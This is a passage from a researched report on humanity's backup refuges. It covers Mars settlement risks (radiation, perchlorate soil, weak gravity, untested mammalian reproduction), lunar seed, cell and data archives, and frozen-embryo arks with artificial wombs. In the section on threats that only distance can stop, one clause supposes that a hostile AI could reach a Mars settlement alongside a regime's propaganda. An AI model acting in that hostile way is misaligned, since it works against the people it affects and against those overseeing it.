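| Sunlight | 43% of Earth's | Almost none for up to two years | Roughly half of normal at worst | Normal | Turyshev; Bardeen; Robock |
| Gravity | 38% of Earth's | Normal | Normal | Normal | Turyshev |

Mars would clearly be better than Earth only for sunlight, and only in the first year or two after a large impact. Even that advantage is unreliable, because dust storms on Mars block light. A storm in 2018 cut the ultraviolet light reaching the Curiosity rover by 95%, according to *Mission Overview and Scientific Contributions from the Mars Science Laboratory Curiosity Rover*. Mars also has far thinner air than Earth. Even at the top of Mount Everest, the pressure is more than 50 times that on Mars.

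Warming would leave Earth furthest ahead of Mars. *Mars as a refuge for humanity?* (2024) quotes the Weinersmiths, who imagine an Earth with mass extinctions, failed crops and more than a billion refugees, and still call it "Eden compared to Mars or the Moon". With 10°C of warming, parts of the tropics would sometimes be too hot and humid for anyone to survive outdoors, but people could live nearer the poles.

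A commentary on the website Science 2.0 applies the same reasoning to asteroids. Small mammals, birds and turtles survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs without tools or stored food, so some humans would probably survive a similar one. Astronomers also think they have found every near-Earth asteroid at least 10 kilometres across. That leaves mainly comets, which, according to the commentary, astronomers should spot a couple of decades ahead. That estimate is optimistic, because they discovered the giant comet Hale-Bopp less than two years before it passed the Sun in 1997, although telescopes have improved since.

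The astrophysicist Caleb Scharf points out in Nautilus' *Mars Is a Second-Rate Backup Plan* (2020) that asteroids strike Mars about twice as often as Earth. But a backup fails only if disaster strikes both places. Scharf's figure of one dinosaur-killing asteroid every 100 million years gives Earth a one-in-a-million chance of being hit per century. The chance of one striking each planet in the same century is about two in a trillion. A self-sufficient Mars settlement would therefore be excellent insurance against impacts, but impacts this large are very unlikely, and some people on Earth would probably survive one anyway.

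The table is a little unfair to Mars because it compares conditions outdoors. Settlers would already live indoors and grow their own food, so an impact winter that starved billions of unprepared people on Earth would hardly affect them. But that advantage would come from their preparation, not from being on Mars. A fair comparison would put the same sealed farm, power plant and stores on both planets. Landing 10,000 tonnes of equipment on Mars for 1,000 people would cost about $16 billion in launches, even at the cost projected for 2040. The same money would pay for eight of Turchin and Green's $2 billion submarine refuges.

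### Radiation and poisonous soil

Early in its mission, the Curiosity rover measured a radiation dose of about 0.64 mSv a day. At that rate, the yearly dose on Mars is nearly 100 times the natural dose on Earth. *Effective dose equivalent estimation for humans on Mars* (Ralha, Teles and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar measured dose of 0.61 mSv a day for the winter of 2015–16, and estimates from four computer models ranging from 0.47 to 0.69 mSv a day.

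The radiation dose rises when the Sun is quiet, because the Sun then deflects fewer cosmic rays. *Crewed Missions to Mars* (2022) reports that the energy absorbed from radiation rose from 180–225 micrograys a day in 2013 to 300–350 in 2020.

Astronauts on the International Space Station receive roughly 0.65 to 0.73 mSv of radiation a day, according to *Radiation environment in exploration-class space missions and plants' responses*. That is about as much as they would receive in the open on Mars, but they usually go home after six months. Settlers in the open on Mars would receive 11,600 mSv over fifty years. They would pass 600 mSv, NASA's career limit for astronauts, in under three years, although NASA calculates doses for that limit somewhat differently.

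A thick layer of soil can block most of the radiation. In a model that Turyshev uses, 5.6 metres of loose soil overhead reduces the dose to 2.9 mSv a year, close to Earth's natural level. A roof of about 19 centimetres is worse than none, raising the dose to 295 mSv a year, because cosmic rays break up atoms in the soil and produce showers of new particles.

Covering 25 square metres of living and working space per person to the full depth would take 210 tonnes of soil each. Robots moving 100 tonnes a day would need nearly six years to do this for 1,000 residents. The residents could then spend about 45 minutes a day outside and stay below 10 mSv a year, so robots would have to do most of the outdoor work.

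Martian soil is poisonous because it contains perchlorates, salts that stop the thyroid gland from taking up the iodine it needs to make hormones. Unborn babies and young children need those hormones for their brains to develop. The Phoenix lander found that perchlorates made up about 0.5% of the soil at its site. The American safety limit for a 70-kilogram adult is about 49 micrograms a day, the amount in 10 milligrams of that soil. Settlers could wash the perchlorates out, since they dissolve easily, or grow crops without soil. Keeping fine dust out of the air and food would be harder.

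### Living in weak gravity

Most evidence about human health off Earth comes from adults who were weightless for about six months. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* (Marchal, Choukér and colleagues, 2024) reviews how spaceflight affects astronauts' immune systems. Among 23 people on long missions, 14 shed herpes viruses that had been dormant. In flight, astronauts' natural killer cells, which attack infected and cancerous cells, were about half as active as those of people on the ground. Astronauts also had more signs of inflammation.

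The effects of weightlessness, radiation and stress are hard to separate. One of the same viruses became active in volunteers who spent 60 days in bed on Earth, so it can become active without extra radiation.

Turyshev cites a study in which nine of 17 astronauts had not fully regained their shin bone density a year after landing. In another, astronauts' eyeballs became slightly shorter in orbit and were still shorter a year later.

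Martian gravity might prevent some of this damage, but the only people who have lived in partial gravity are the 12 Apollo astronauts who landed on the Moon, and none of them stayed much longer than three days.

The best evidence on the effects of partial gravity comes from mice. Researchers sent 24 of them to the space station in 2023, according to Scientific American's *24 mice launched to orbit in 2023*, and used a centrifuge to compare weightlessness with 33%, 67% and 100% of Earth's gravity. *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function and myofiber type* reports that 33% preserved the size of a calf muscle, but some of its slow, fatigue-resistant fibres still changed into faster ones. At 67%, the fibres did not change and the mice kept their grip strength.

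The study's critical threshold of 67% of Earth's gravity is uncertain because no mice lived at any level between 33% and 67%. The true threshold could be just below Mars's 38% or well above it, and it may differ between organs. In two other experiments, mice that spent about 25 days at the Moon's gravity, one sixth of Earth's, had nearly 30% less spongy bone in part of the thigh bone than mice on the ground.

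Settlers could try to make up for Mars's weaker gravity by spending time in rotating buildings. Nautilus calls this impractical on a planet, but Turyshev calculates that a building circling at a radius of 207 metres twice a minute would give its occupants full Earth gravity, though its floors would have to tilt by 68 degrees. Short sessions may not be enough, since half an hour a day in a centrifuge did not fully protect volunteers during 60 days of bed rest.

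### Can mammals reproduce off Earth?

Even with a good air supply, a settlement would eventually fail as a refuge if its children did not grow up healthy. Researchers have tested separate steps of reproduction in space, but never the whole cycle.

The first attempt to mate rats in space was in 1979, when five females and two males spent 18.5 days aboard the Soviet satellite Cosmos-1129. Two females later showed signs of early pregnancy, but none gave birth. *Microgravity impairs endocrine signaling and reproductive health of women* describes these as failed pregnancies, while *Reproduction and the Early Development of Vertebrates in Space* reports no clear evidence that embryos had died. The comparison rats on the ground did not become pregnant either, so the experiment is poor evidence that weightlessness was the cause. All the females later had normal litters on Earth.

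Other rats conceived on Earth, flew while pregnant and gave birth after they returned. Those on Cosmos-1514 had lighter fetuses with less developed skeletons, and more of their pups died in the first week. In two later American experiments, pregnancy length and litter size were normal. National Geographic's *Can Humans Get Pregnant in Space?* describes rats that flew in mid-pregnancy and had twice as many contractions as usual when they gave birth.

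Researchers sent frozen mouse embryos to the space station in 2021, and some developed there over four days to the stage just before they would attach to the womb. But weightlessness may disrupt the more delicate steps before that. In tests with human, mouse and pig cells, simulated weightlessness made it harder for sperm to find their way and harmed fertilisation and early embryos (Nature Asia's *Microgravity hinders egg fertilisation and early embryo development* (2026)). The machines used in such tests only imitate weightlessness, by constantly turning the cells.

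Mice that breed after returning to Earth have done better. Matsumura, Noda and colleagues (2019) found in *Male mice, caged in the International Space Station for 35 days* that males fathered healthy young after 35 days on the station. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in *China's "space mouse" Births Third Healthy Litter* (2026) that a female that spent two weeks on China's Tiangong station in 2025 had produced three healthy litters by March 2026.

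A longer experiment gives more cause for concern. In 2026, Hong and colleagues reported on female mice that spent 42 days in space and mated five days after landing. They became pregnant almost as easily as usual, but their daughters had fewer litters and pups over nine months. The granddaughters also had fewer eggs in reserve, even though they were the first generation to grow from eggs that had never been in space. Turyshev notes that the cause could be radiation, weightlessness or the stress of launch and landing. A healthy first litter therefore doesn't show that later generations will stay fertile.

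Much has never been tested at all:

- No human has conceived, been pregnant or given birth in space, as far as anyone knows.
- No mammal has gone from conception to birth there, let alone grown up and had healthy young of its own.
- No mammal has gone through pregnancy at the gravity of Mars or the Moon.
- No child has lived off Earth, and nobody has spent a lifetime in weak gravity and Martian radiation.

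Animal experiments could answer some of these questions before anyone has a baby on Mars. Turyshev sketches a test with six levels of gravity that would need at least 828 animals, and more if researchers followed litters. Even then, the first children would be part of an experiment. After 300 births without a particular serious problem, doctors could be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1% of babies. A settlement of 1,000 with 13 births a year would take 23 years to reach 300 births.

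### What only distance can stop

Robert Zubrin, one of the best-known advocates of settling Mars, does not defend it as an escape from a ruined Earth. In *Why We Should Settle Mars* (Quillette, 2023), a hostile review of the Weinersmiths' *A City on Mars*, he counts that idea among the "silly and/or morally repugnant" ones they ridicule. He argues instead that settlers would produce useful inventions and show nations that they need not fight over land.

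Zubrin challenges the Weinersmiths on habitability, arguing that people need ingenuity to survive on Earth too, because its winters, germs and predators would kill anyone who arrived unprepared. That is a good reason to think people could live on Mars, but it doesn't show that they would be safer there than in a place where they need less equipment.

The strongest reply is that fertile soil doesn't stop a germ, an army or a secret police force, and may even attract the last two. Strickland's *The Earth, space settlement, and the hard drive analogy* defends comparing space settlement to backing up a computer. People often keep a backup in another building so that one fire can't destroy both copies. Whether humanity's backup needs to be on another planet depends on the threat.

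In most pandemics, Mars probably wouldn't be safer than a remote refuge on Earth with a strict quarantine. The flight to Mars takes at least six months and ships can leave only about every 26 months, so most infections would become apparent on the way. Science 2.0 suggests remote communities on Earth that quarantine every arrival for six months. This gives the same delay for far less money, although people could evade the quarantine more easily than they could reach Mars without permission. Neither method reliably stops an infection that can stay dormant for years.

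Mars would have an advantage over Earth against a germ that lives in soil and water, such as hypothetical mirror bacteria. These could permanently surround every refuge on Earth, but they would struggle to spread on the cold, dry surface of Mars. Filtered shelters on Earth are still much cheaper. At $10,000 per person per year, fifty years of materials would cost $500,000 per person, a thousandth of Donofrio and Kirk's lowest estimate for each original Mars settler. But those shelters depend on outside supplies, unlike a self-sufficient Mars settlement.

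Nuclear war is an easier catastrophe for a refuge on Earth to survive. Nobody has much reason to bomb a remote island such as Kerguelen, and with a large food store, its people could survive the nuclear winter afterwards. Mars would be farther from the attack. A nuclear missile can cross the world in about half an hour, while a weapon would take months to reach Mars, and soot and fallout would never get there. But the war would probably end launches from Earth, so a settlement on Mars would have to be fully self-sufficient.

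If a hostile regime controlled all of Earth, the distance to Mars would protect people better than any hiding place on Earth. The regime could spend decades searching every island and bunker, and the people it found could hardly resist. Sending police or soldiers to Mars would be slow and very expensive, but this would protect the settlers only while the regime thought they were not worth the trouble. The regime would also control the launch sites, so it could cut off any settlement that still needed parts from Earth. It could send armed robots if it cared enough. Its propaganda would reach Mars within minutes, and a hostile AI could too.

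Turyshev gives a rule for deciding when the extra protection is worth the price. If other benefits are equal, Mars is the better choice when

p × (q − e) > extra cost ÷ value of avoiding extinction.

Here p is the chance of the catastrophe, q is the chance that the Mars settlement would survive it, and e is the share of the danger that the best alternative on Earth would remove. Suppose the extra cost is a thousandth of what society would pay to avoid extinction, and the alternative on Earth removes half the danger. If the settlement has a 90% chance of surviving, Mars is worth the extra cost when p is above 0.25%. If its chance is 60%, p must be above 1%. If Mars protects no better than the alternative, no value of p justifies the extra cost.

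These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the type of threat matters. For impacts, nuclear winter and warming, a good refuge on Earth should do about as well as Mars or better. Prevention would also compete for the same money. The Scientific American opinion article *Mars Can Wait. Questions Surround Settlements on Other Worlds* argues that food security, asteroid deflection and pandemic preparedness are far more cost-effective.

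The Weinersmiths write that a second home for humanity on Mars would not help in any catastrophe this century but might in the next. They compare it to a cathedral whose builders would not live to see it finished. Until the settlement could sustain itself, its builders would have to keep Earth able to supply it.

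## Can archives on the Moon preserve what survivors would need?

An archive is the cheapest kind of backup because it stores information, seeds or living cells without keeping anyone alive. A lunar archive could outlast almost any building on Earth, but survivors on Earth would need a space programme to reach it. Many copies in ordinary places on Earth would probably help them more. A lunar archive would be more useful to people already living on the Moon.

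### The seed vault on Svalbard

The best working model is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside a mountain about 1,300 kilometres from the North Pole. It stores duplicates of seeds from other seed banks for free, so a bank that loses its collection can get it back. The vault held 1,401,285 samples by June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). It has room for 4.5 million samples of up to 500 seeds each.

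Refrigeration keeps the seeds at −18°C. If it failed, the frozen ground would hold them at about −3°C. As a rough rule, a seed's storage life halves with every 5°C of warming, so the seeds would age about eight times faster but would not die at once.

Civil war in Syria cut off ICARDA, a research centre for farming in dry regions, from its seed bank near Aleppo. In 2015 it began withdrawing its duplicate seeds from the Svalbard vault. It grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh seeds back. The rescue relied on working transport, trained staff and safe fields, which survivors of a global catastrophe might not have.

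The vault also needs some looking after. Mary Hagedorn, a Smithsonian biologist who wants a similar store on the Moon, said in Salon's *Luna's ark* (2024) that flooding could have damaged the vault if nobody had been there.

The seeds also could not feed anyone at first, so survivors would need other food while they built up the crop. If every seed grew and each plant produced 20 new seeds, 500 wheat grains would become 1.6 billion after five harvests. That is about 64 tonnes, enough grain for some 300 people for a year.

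### What cold, time and radiation do

Most damage in storage is chemical, and cold slows it down. The Arrhenius law gives the rate of a reaction as

k = A × e^(−E/RT),

where T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, E is the energy needed to start the reaction and A is a constant. If E is 50 kilojoules per mole, the reaction runs about 21 times slower at −18°C than at 20°C. At −196°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, it runs about 10²⁵ times slower, so chemical decay practically stops.

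Dry seeds keep well at −18°C, but the seeds of cocoa, mango and some other tropical plants die when they dry out. Animal cells contain much more water, and ice crystals can tear them apart. To prevent this, biologists add a kind of antifreeze and cool the cells below about −135°C, where the remaining water behaves like glass and crystals can't grow.

*Integrating Assisted Reproductive Technologies, Biobanking, and Genomic Rescue for Endangered Wildlife* reports that sperm and loose cells usually tolerate freezing better than eggs, which are large and full of fat. Fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells found in skin, are useful because biologists can clone an animal from them or turn them into stem cells.

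DNA lasts longer than living cells, but it breaks into ever shorter pieces. In 2012, Morten Allentoft and colleagues studied the bones of extinct moa birds and estimated that a stretch of 242 DNA letters has a half-life of 521 years at 13°C. DNA lasts much longer in the cold, and researchers have recovered fragments about two million years old from frozen ground in Greenland. These fragments can reveal which species lived there, but nobody can grow an animal from them.

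Radiation also limits how long frozen cells would last on the Moon. Cells can't repair their DNA while frozen, so the damage builds up until someone thaws them. China's Chang'e-4 lander measured about 13 micrograys an hour on the Moon's surface. At that rate, a sample would absorb 10 grays, enough to kill most dividing animal cells, in less than 90 years. If several metres of soil cut the dose to 1 milligray a year, the same amount would take 10,000 years to build up. That might still be too short, because survivors in Hanson's thought experiment could need up to 20,000 years to regain today's technology.

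Drying is an alternative to deep cold. Japanese researchers kept freeze-dried mouse sperm on the International Space Station for nearly six years and then produced healthy pups from it. *Assessing the tolerance to room temperature and viability of freeze-dried mice spermatozoa* argues that such sperm could last for long periods at room temperature. The same study calls lunar lava tubes ideal for storing sperm and eggs, but says using them is unrealistic with current technology.

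### Frozen cells in a lunar crater

No natural place on Earth is cold enough to preserve animal cells. The lowest air temperature on record, in Antarctica, is −89°C. In *Safeguarding Earth's biodiversity by creating a lunar biorepository* (2024), Hagedorn and colleagues therefore propose a store in a permanently shadowed crater near the Moon's south pole, with a target temperature of about −196°C and no power supply. They would start with skin cells from endangered animals and eventually want to freeze cells from most animal species on Earth, according to Universe Today's *Scientists Want to Use the Moon to Safeguard Earth's Biodiversity*.

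The floor of Shackleton, the best-known of these craters, averages about −183°C, slightly warmer than liquid nitrogen but well below the −135°C needed to preserve cells. However, *Lunar Silicon Cavity* (2026), a proposal to put an extremely stable laser in a shadowed crater, notes that the low Sun casts very long shadows, which make precise landings difficult. The craters may also contain ice that would be useful to a lunar base, and mining it could warm or disturb the store.

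The project is still at an early stage. The team has frozen skin from the starry goby, a reef fish, and plans to test packaging against radiation, first on Earth and then on the space station. A related proposal would send a small insulated capsule to the Moon with a refrigerator to keep samples at −196°C on the way. Its designers hoped to have the capsule ready within one or two years, according to Universe Today's *Preserving Life's Blueprint Beyond the Earth*, but the full store would take decades.

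Hagedorn presents the proposed lunar biorepository as a way to offset natural disasters and perhaps to help space travellers, not as insurance against the end of the world. "If Earth is biologically destroyed this biorepository won't matter," she says in the University of Minnesota's *Scientists propose plan to store bio samples on the Moon* (2024).

In *Lunar Pits and Lava Tubes for a Modern Ark* (2021), the engineer Jekan Thangavelautham and his students proposed a much larger archive of seeds, sperm, eggs and DNA, stored in caves that ancient lava left under the Moon's surface. With 50 samples from each of 6.7 million species, the archive would hold 335 million samples and need about 250 launches. Smithsonian Magazine reports that 500 samples per species might be necessary, which would mean 3.35 billion samples and, at the same packing density, about 2,500 launches.

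At about $70 million per rocket, the launches for even the smaller version would cost roughly $17.5 billion, excluding landers, robots and the store itself. Thangavelautham called the figures "back of the envelope" calculations.

Lava tubes offer good protection from radiation and small meteorites, but they aren't cold enough to preserve cells. In BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A Lunar Ark seed vault on the Moon could ensure Earth's survival*, Thangavelautham said that the tubes stay at about −20°C and that the team still had to work out how to cool the samples to between −180 and −196°C. The samples may need even more cooling than that suggests, because in 2022 Tyler Horvath and colleagues calculated that the shaded part of one lunar pit stays at about 17°C. The ark's refrigerators would have to run through every two-week night, and a long power failure would ruin the collection, a problem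 that Hagedorn's crater avoids.

Thangavelautham also suggested starting with a copy of Svalbard's seeds. If each sample weighed 10 grams, the present collection would weigh 14 tonnes. Landing it on the Moon would cost about $17 billion at the $1.2 million per kilogram that the company Astrobotic has advertised. Norway built the original vault for about $9 million. Larger landers should lower the delivery price, but it would have to fall more than a thousandfold for landing the seeds to cost as little as building that vault.

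### Libraries on metal and glass

Information is far lighter than seeds. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, compare several ways to store it:

| Material | Projected life | Capacity | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blu-ray disc with a glassy coating | 1,000 years | 100 gigabytes | A disc drive and a computer |
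| Etched nickel | 10,000 years on Earth | Tens of thousands of pages per disc | A microscope |
| Ceramic tablet | 1 million years | 5 million characters | A magnifier or microscope |
| Tungsten in silicon nitride | 1 million years or more | Up to 100 gigabytes on a DVD-sized disc | A powerful microscope and a way to decode the data |
| Laser-written quartz | Billions of years | 360 terabytes on a coin-sized piece | A special optical reader and a computer |

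The longest lifetimes are extrapolations from short tests, often at high temperatures. When Turchin and Denkenberger wrote, researchers had recorded only a small text in quartz, so its capacity of 360 terabytes was also a projection. The materials in the table that hold the most data are usually the hardest to read. Nickel should last longer on the Moon than on Earth because the Moon has no air or water to corrode it. Small meteorites wear away lunar rock by only about a millimetre every million years.

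The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, has sent several nickel libraries towards the Moon. The first, a stack of 25 thin discs, weighed about 100 grams in total. It held 200 gigabytes of digital data and more than 20,000 pages as tiny images, according to the Long Now Foundation's *A Lunar Library*. At Astrobotic's advertised price, landing 100 grams would cost $120,000.

| Archive | Mission | Status in December 2026 |
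|---|---|---|
| Lunar Library I | Beresheet, 2019 | Crashed at more than 3,000 km/h; may be intact |
| Lunar Library II, over 60 million pages | Peregrine, January 2024 | Never reached the Moon; may be in the South Pacific |
| Galactic Legacy Archive | Odysseus, February 2024 | On the Moon, aboard a lander that tipped over |
| Lonestar's small data centre | Athena, March 2025 | Worked on the way; lander tipped over |
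| UNESCO disc in 275 languages | Resilience, June 2025 | Crashed |
| GLPH nickel archive | Griffin-1, January 2027 | Awaiting launch |
| Lunar BioVault | LUVMI-M rover | Announced without a launch date |

Only one of the Arch Mission Foundation's three copies of its archive is known to have landed intact. That copy includes the English Wikipedia and a guide to thousands of languages, but no DNA, according to the foundation's *Galactic Legacy Archive (Intuitive Machines, 2024)*. The founder believes the first copy survived its crash, which is reasonable because it is a stack of metal discs, but nobody has checked.

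The two newest projects would also carry information rather than living material. Astrobotic (2025) says the nickel documents on Griffin-1 should survive for millions of years. The BioVault would store the genome sequences of known species on a solid-state memory module, along with messages from students. Space Applications Services' *From Malta to the Moon* (2026) describes the BioVault as partly symbolic. A genome sequence is much less useful than a frozen cell, because nobody can yet build an animal from its sequence alone.

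### How would survivors use it?

If a pandemic left only a few thousand people in scattered villages, someone would have to remember that the archive existed, perhaps for many generations. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, raise this problem for archives on Earth, which survivors might not find for a long time. The Memory of Mankind project, which stores ceramic tablets in an Austrian salt mine, tries to solve it by giving people small tokens with a map. Survivors without rockets could not reach an archive on the Moon even if they knew where it was.

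A robot might bring the material back, as Chang'e-6 did with lunar soil weighing about as much as a hundred samples of 500 wheat grains each. But a return rocket for an archive would have to work after decades in lunar dust and cold. It would also need automatic systems to choose when to launch and where to land, because there might be nobody left to command it.

Frozen cells would be harder to return than seeds. *Volatile Sample Return in the Solar System* (2020) predicts that materials that absorb heat as they melt could keep a capsule between 0 and −100°C during landing. Colder samples would need much better technology. Under the plan for returning frozen comet material in *Cryogenic Cometary Sample Return* (2020), a team would meet the capsule and move the sample to another refrigerator. Surviving villagers would have to do the same with animal cells, then find a cloning laboratory and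 a suitable surrogate mother.

Robert Shapiro, a chemist who campaigned for a lunar sanctuary, proposed an archive that would transmit its contents by radio after a disaster, so survivors would not need a rocket to retrieve them. Turchin and Denkenberger call this "a weak idea", because anyone who could keep a working receiver on Earth could store the data beside it. They also doubt that a transmitter could last more than several hundred years.

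That objection is strong, but a survivor may find a radio and have no library. A lunar station could broadcast spoken lessons on clean water, crops and childbirth to very simple equipment. But sending a 100-gigabyte encyclopedia at 10 kilobits a second would take about two and a half years, and the survivors would need a computer to receive it. Storing the encyclopedia on a memory card in advance would be far easier.

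Even a readable archive may leave out what its readers need. In the 2000s, American engineers struggled for years to reproduce Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that their predecessors had made in the 1980s. The old process had relied on an impurity that nobody had recorded as important. Ezell and colleagues want archivists to seek out descriptions of technical processes that have never been written down. That would help, but people also learn by practising under someone who has the skill. An AI model stored with the archive could fill some of the gaps for as long as its computer worked.

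### A library for people already on the Moon

Ezell and colleagues avoid most of the retrieval problem by designing their archive for lunar settlers. The settlers could repair it and replace old drives, so the data would not have to last for millions of years. The archive would also record the catastrophe as it happened, like an aircraft's black box.

By their estimates, all books and journal articles would take up about 145 terabytes, and adding films, satellite images and genomes would bring the total to about 10,700 terabytes. Turchin and Denkenberger give a storage density of 5 terabytes per kilogram for coated discs. At that density, the discs would weigh 29 kilograms for the books and articles and about 2.1 tonnes for the whole collection.

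A laser could send updates from Earth. Ezell and colleagues assume a speed of 622 megabits a second, which a NASA test achieved from lunar orbit to Earth in 2013. From Earth to lunar orbit, the test reached only 20 megabits a second, or about 79 terabytes a year. That would still cover the roughly 41 terabytes of new books, articles and films they expect each year, but sending the full collection would take about 135 years, so the first lander would have to carry most of it, as they propose.

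Crews at NASA's planned outpost near the south pole, described in Baird's *Moon Base* (2026), could look after such an archive. But they would need deliveries from Earth, and if those stopped, they might not live long enough to use it. Ezell and colleagues accept that the plan depends on how self-sufficient the settlement is.

Turchin and Denkenberger propose a lunar archive for another intelligent species, which might evolve in around 100 million years if humans died out but other animals survived. The archive would hold data and human DNA, possibly with frozen embryos, buried near a lunar pole and marked with a huge geometric pattern. The new species could learn how humanity died out and might choose to recreate it. An archive on the Moon would serve this purpose better than one on Earth, but the plan relies on biological material lasting far longer than any in the Greenland ice, and on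 the goodwill of a species that may never exist.

### More copies on Earth

For human survivors, copies on Earth have better odds than they might seem to. Let q be the chance that a catastrophe destroys any one copy, and c the chance of a common-cause failure that destroys all of them. With n copies, the chance of losing everything is

c + (1 − c) × qⁿ.

If each copy on Earth has a 50% chance of being lost independently (q), and there is a 1% chance that a single event destroys them all (c), one copy has a 50.5% chance of loss, and ten copies have a 1.1% chance of all being lost. Adding copies on Earth can't reduce the chance of losing everything below 1%, but putting one on the Moon could. However, an event that destroyed every library, mine and bunker on Earth would probably leave few people here to read the lunar copy.

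Frozen animal cells are the best argument for putting archives on the Moon. The San Diego Frozen Zoo has more than 10,000 living cell cultures, eggs, sperm and embryos from nearly 1,000 kinds of animal, and keeps duplicates in several places, according to *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation*. All such collections need regular supplies of liquid nitrogen or power. A worldwide industrial collapse could destroy them all within months, while cells in a shadowed lunar crater stayed frozen. A civilisation that later regained spaceflight and cloning could use those cells to restore lost species.

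Survivors would need seeds and practical instructions much sooner, and the best place to keep them is where people already live. The Arch Mission Foundation has itself put a library in an underground research centre in Switzerland. Landing one kilogram on the Moon costs $1.2 million, enough to give a $100 set of printed manuals to each of 12,000 villages, islands and shelters.

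## Could robots raise people from frozen embryos?

Nobody can yet turn a frozen embryo into a baby without a human womb, and nobody knows whether machines alone could bring up a healthy child. Storing embryos is easier, and women have given birth to babies from embryos frozen for decades. A refuge with even a few women could use frozen embryos much sooner, because the women could carry the pregnancies.

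### What the embryos would save

Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012), in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, proposed sending frozen embryos to another star instead of a living crew. After arrival, machines would grow the embryos in artificial wombs and raise the first generation. A ship carrying adults must either travel extremely fast or support many generations on the way, but an embryo ship could travel slowly because its passengers would stay frozen. Crowl and colleagues think solar sails, which are thin mirrors pushed by sunlight, could launch such a mission with near-term technology once artificial wombs were ready.

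The embryos would weigh almost nothing. If each one were stored in a one-gram plastic straw, 10,000 would weigh 10 kilograms. Donofrio and Kirk allow 800 tonnes of food and water just to get 1,000 adults to Mars. The embryos could also come from thousands of unrelated parents, which would prevent inbreeding. But the ship would still need artificial wombs, robots, a power plant and machines to build a habitat and grow food, all working before the first baby was born.

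Being able to keep embryos frozen for long periods matters most for travel to other stars. At the speed of Voyager 1, about 17 kilometres per second, a spacecraft would take 75,000 years to reach the nearest one. The trip to Mars takes only about six months, so adults can go there and conceive and bear children themselves.

The plan makes more sense closer to Earth, as a backup for a refuge. Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, suggests replacing some of the adults in a bunker with frozen embryos. For catastrophes that outlast any bunker, he suggests putting embryos and androids in orbit, to return once Earth is habitable again.

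A refuge with women living in it doesn't need artificial wombs, because they could carry donated embryos themselves. Suppose ten women are each willing to have four children this way. If a third of the embryos transferred lead to a birth, 120 embryos would produce 40 children who are unrelated to one another. An ordinary fertility clinic could do this today. Even a crew of 20 would have a much more genetically varied next generation as a result.

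### How long can an embryo stay frozen?

In July 2025 a boy was born in Ohio from an embryo frozen for about 30 years, a case covered in KOA's *'World's Oldest Baby' Born* (2025). In September 2026 a 54-year-old Greek woman had a daughter from an embryo frozen for 22 years, according to ABC News' *After tragedy, a couple welcomes a daughter born from an embryo frozen* (2026). These cases show that embryos can remain viable after decades in storage, but not how often storage fails.

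Radiation, rather than chemical decay, probably limits how long embryos can last in liquid nitrogen. In 1977 David Whittingham and colleagues exposed frozen mouse embryos to roughly 2 grays of radiation, as much as they would receive from natural sources in about 2,000 years, and found no clear harm. A well-shielded store on Earth should therefore keep embryos safe for many centuries if it stays cold.

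Radiation is much stronger in space. On its way to Mars, the Curiosity rover's detector measured about 0.48 milligrays a day inside the spacecraft. At that rate, embryos would absorb 2 grays in about 11 years and 10 grays, which is probably lethal, in 57. Even a ship moving at 1% of the speed of light, far faster than any yet built, would take 424 years to reach the nearest star, and its embryos would absorb about 74 grays at the same rate.

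In a reply to a critic, Edwards points out that embryos are easier to shield than astronauts because they take up so little room. But blocking cosmic rays takes a thick shield, however small the target is. Five metres of water on every side of a small flask would weigh about 520 tonnes. IKAROS, the Japanese craft that first used a solar sail to travel between planets, weighed about 310 kilograms. So the shield may rule out the light, cheap ship that made the idea attractive.

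### From embryo to newborn

Complete ectogenesis means growing an embryo to birth outside the body. No one has done it with any mammal. Researchers have grown early embryos in dishes and bottles, and have kept premature animals alive in artificial wombs.

*Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems* (Liu, Zhang and He, 2026) reviews work on growing early mammalian embryos outside the womb. The longest-running mouse experiment began with embryos at day 5.5. The team kept them still until day 8.5, then moved them to slowly turning bottles and adjusted the oxygen at each stage. By day 11 the embryos had beating hearts and the beginnings of organs. But the team had taken them from their mothers after they had implanted in the womb, so the experiment skipped implantation.

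In 2023, two teams grew monkey embryos to day 25. More than a third survived that long in one experiment and more than a fifth in the other. Researchers have grown human embryos to day 14, the limit under a widely used ethical rule. With one of the better methods, 23.4% survived.

Scientists also make embryo-like structures from stem cells, without sperm or eggs. *The astonishing embryo models of Jacob Hanna* (2025) reports that Hanna's company, Renewal Bio, has grown human ones to the equivalent of at least day 28. These models are poor evidence that embryo settlement could work, because only one or two in a hundred form properly, and even those aren't true embryos. In June 2025 an ethics committee of the International Society for Stem Cell Research called attempts to bring such models to viability unsafe and unethical. A former student of Hanna's hopes to grow an ordinary mouse embryo to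 birth in an incubator, which would be the most important result yet for this proposal.

Doctors hope to use artificial wombs to help babies born at 22 to 24 weeks, whose lungs aren't ready for air. In animal experiments, the artificial womb holds the fetus in warm, sterile fluid. Tubes in the umbilical cord carry its blood through a device that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. In the most successful designs, the animal's own heart pumps the blood.

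The record for keeping a fetus alive in an artificial womb is still 28 days, which a team in Philadelphia reached with lambs in 2017 (De Bie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates*). The lambs' lungs and brains developed normally. The team has since supported smaller lambs, removed from the womb at 90 to 95 days of gestation, for up to 21 days. Other groups have had more trouble. In a Japanese and Australian experiment, one of seven lambs had a brain injury, and a Toronto team managed to connect only 12 of 127 piglets to its system.

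| Animal | Normal pregnancy | Longest result outside the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 19–20 days | Day 5.5 to day 11 |
| Monkey | About 160 days | To day 25 |
| Human | 266 days | To day 14 |
| Pig | About 115 days | About 2 days, starting around day 100 |
| Sheep | About 147 days | 28 days, starting after day 105 |

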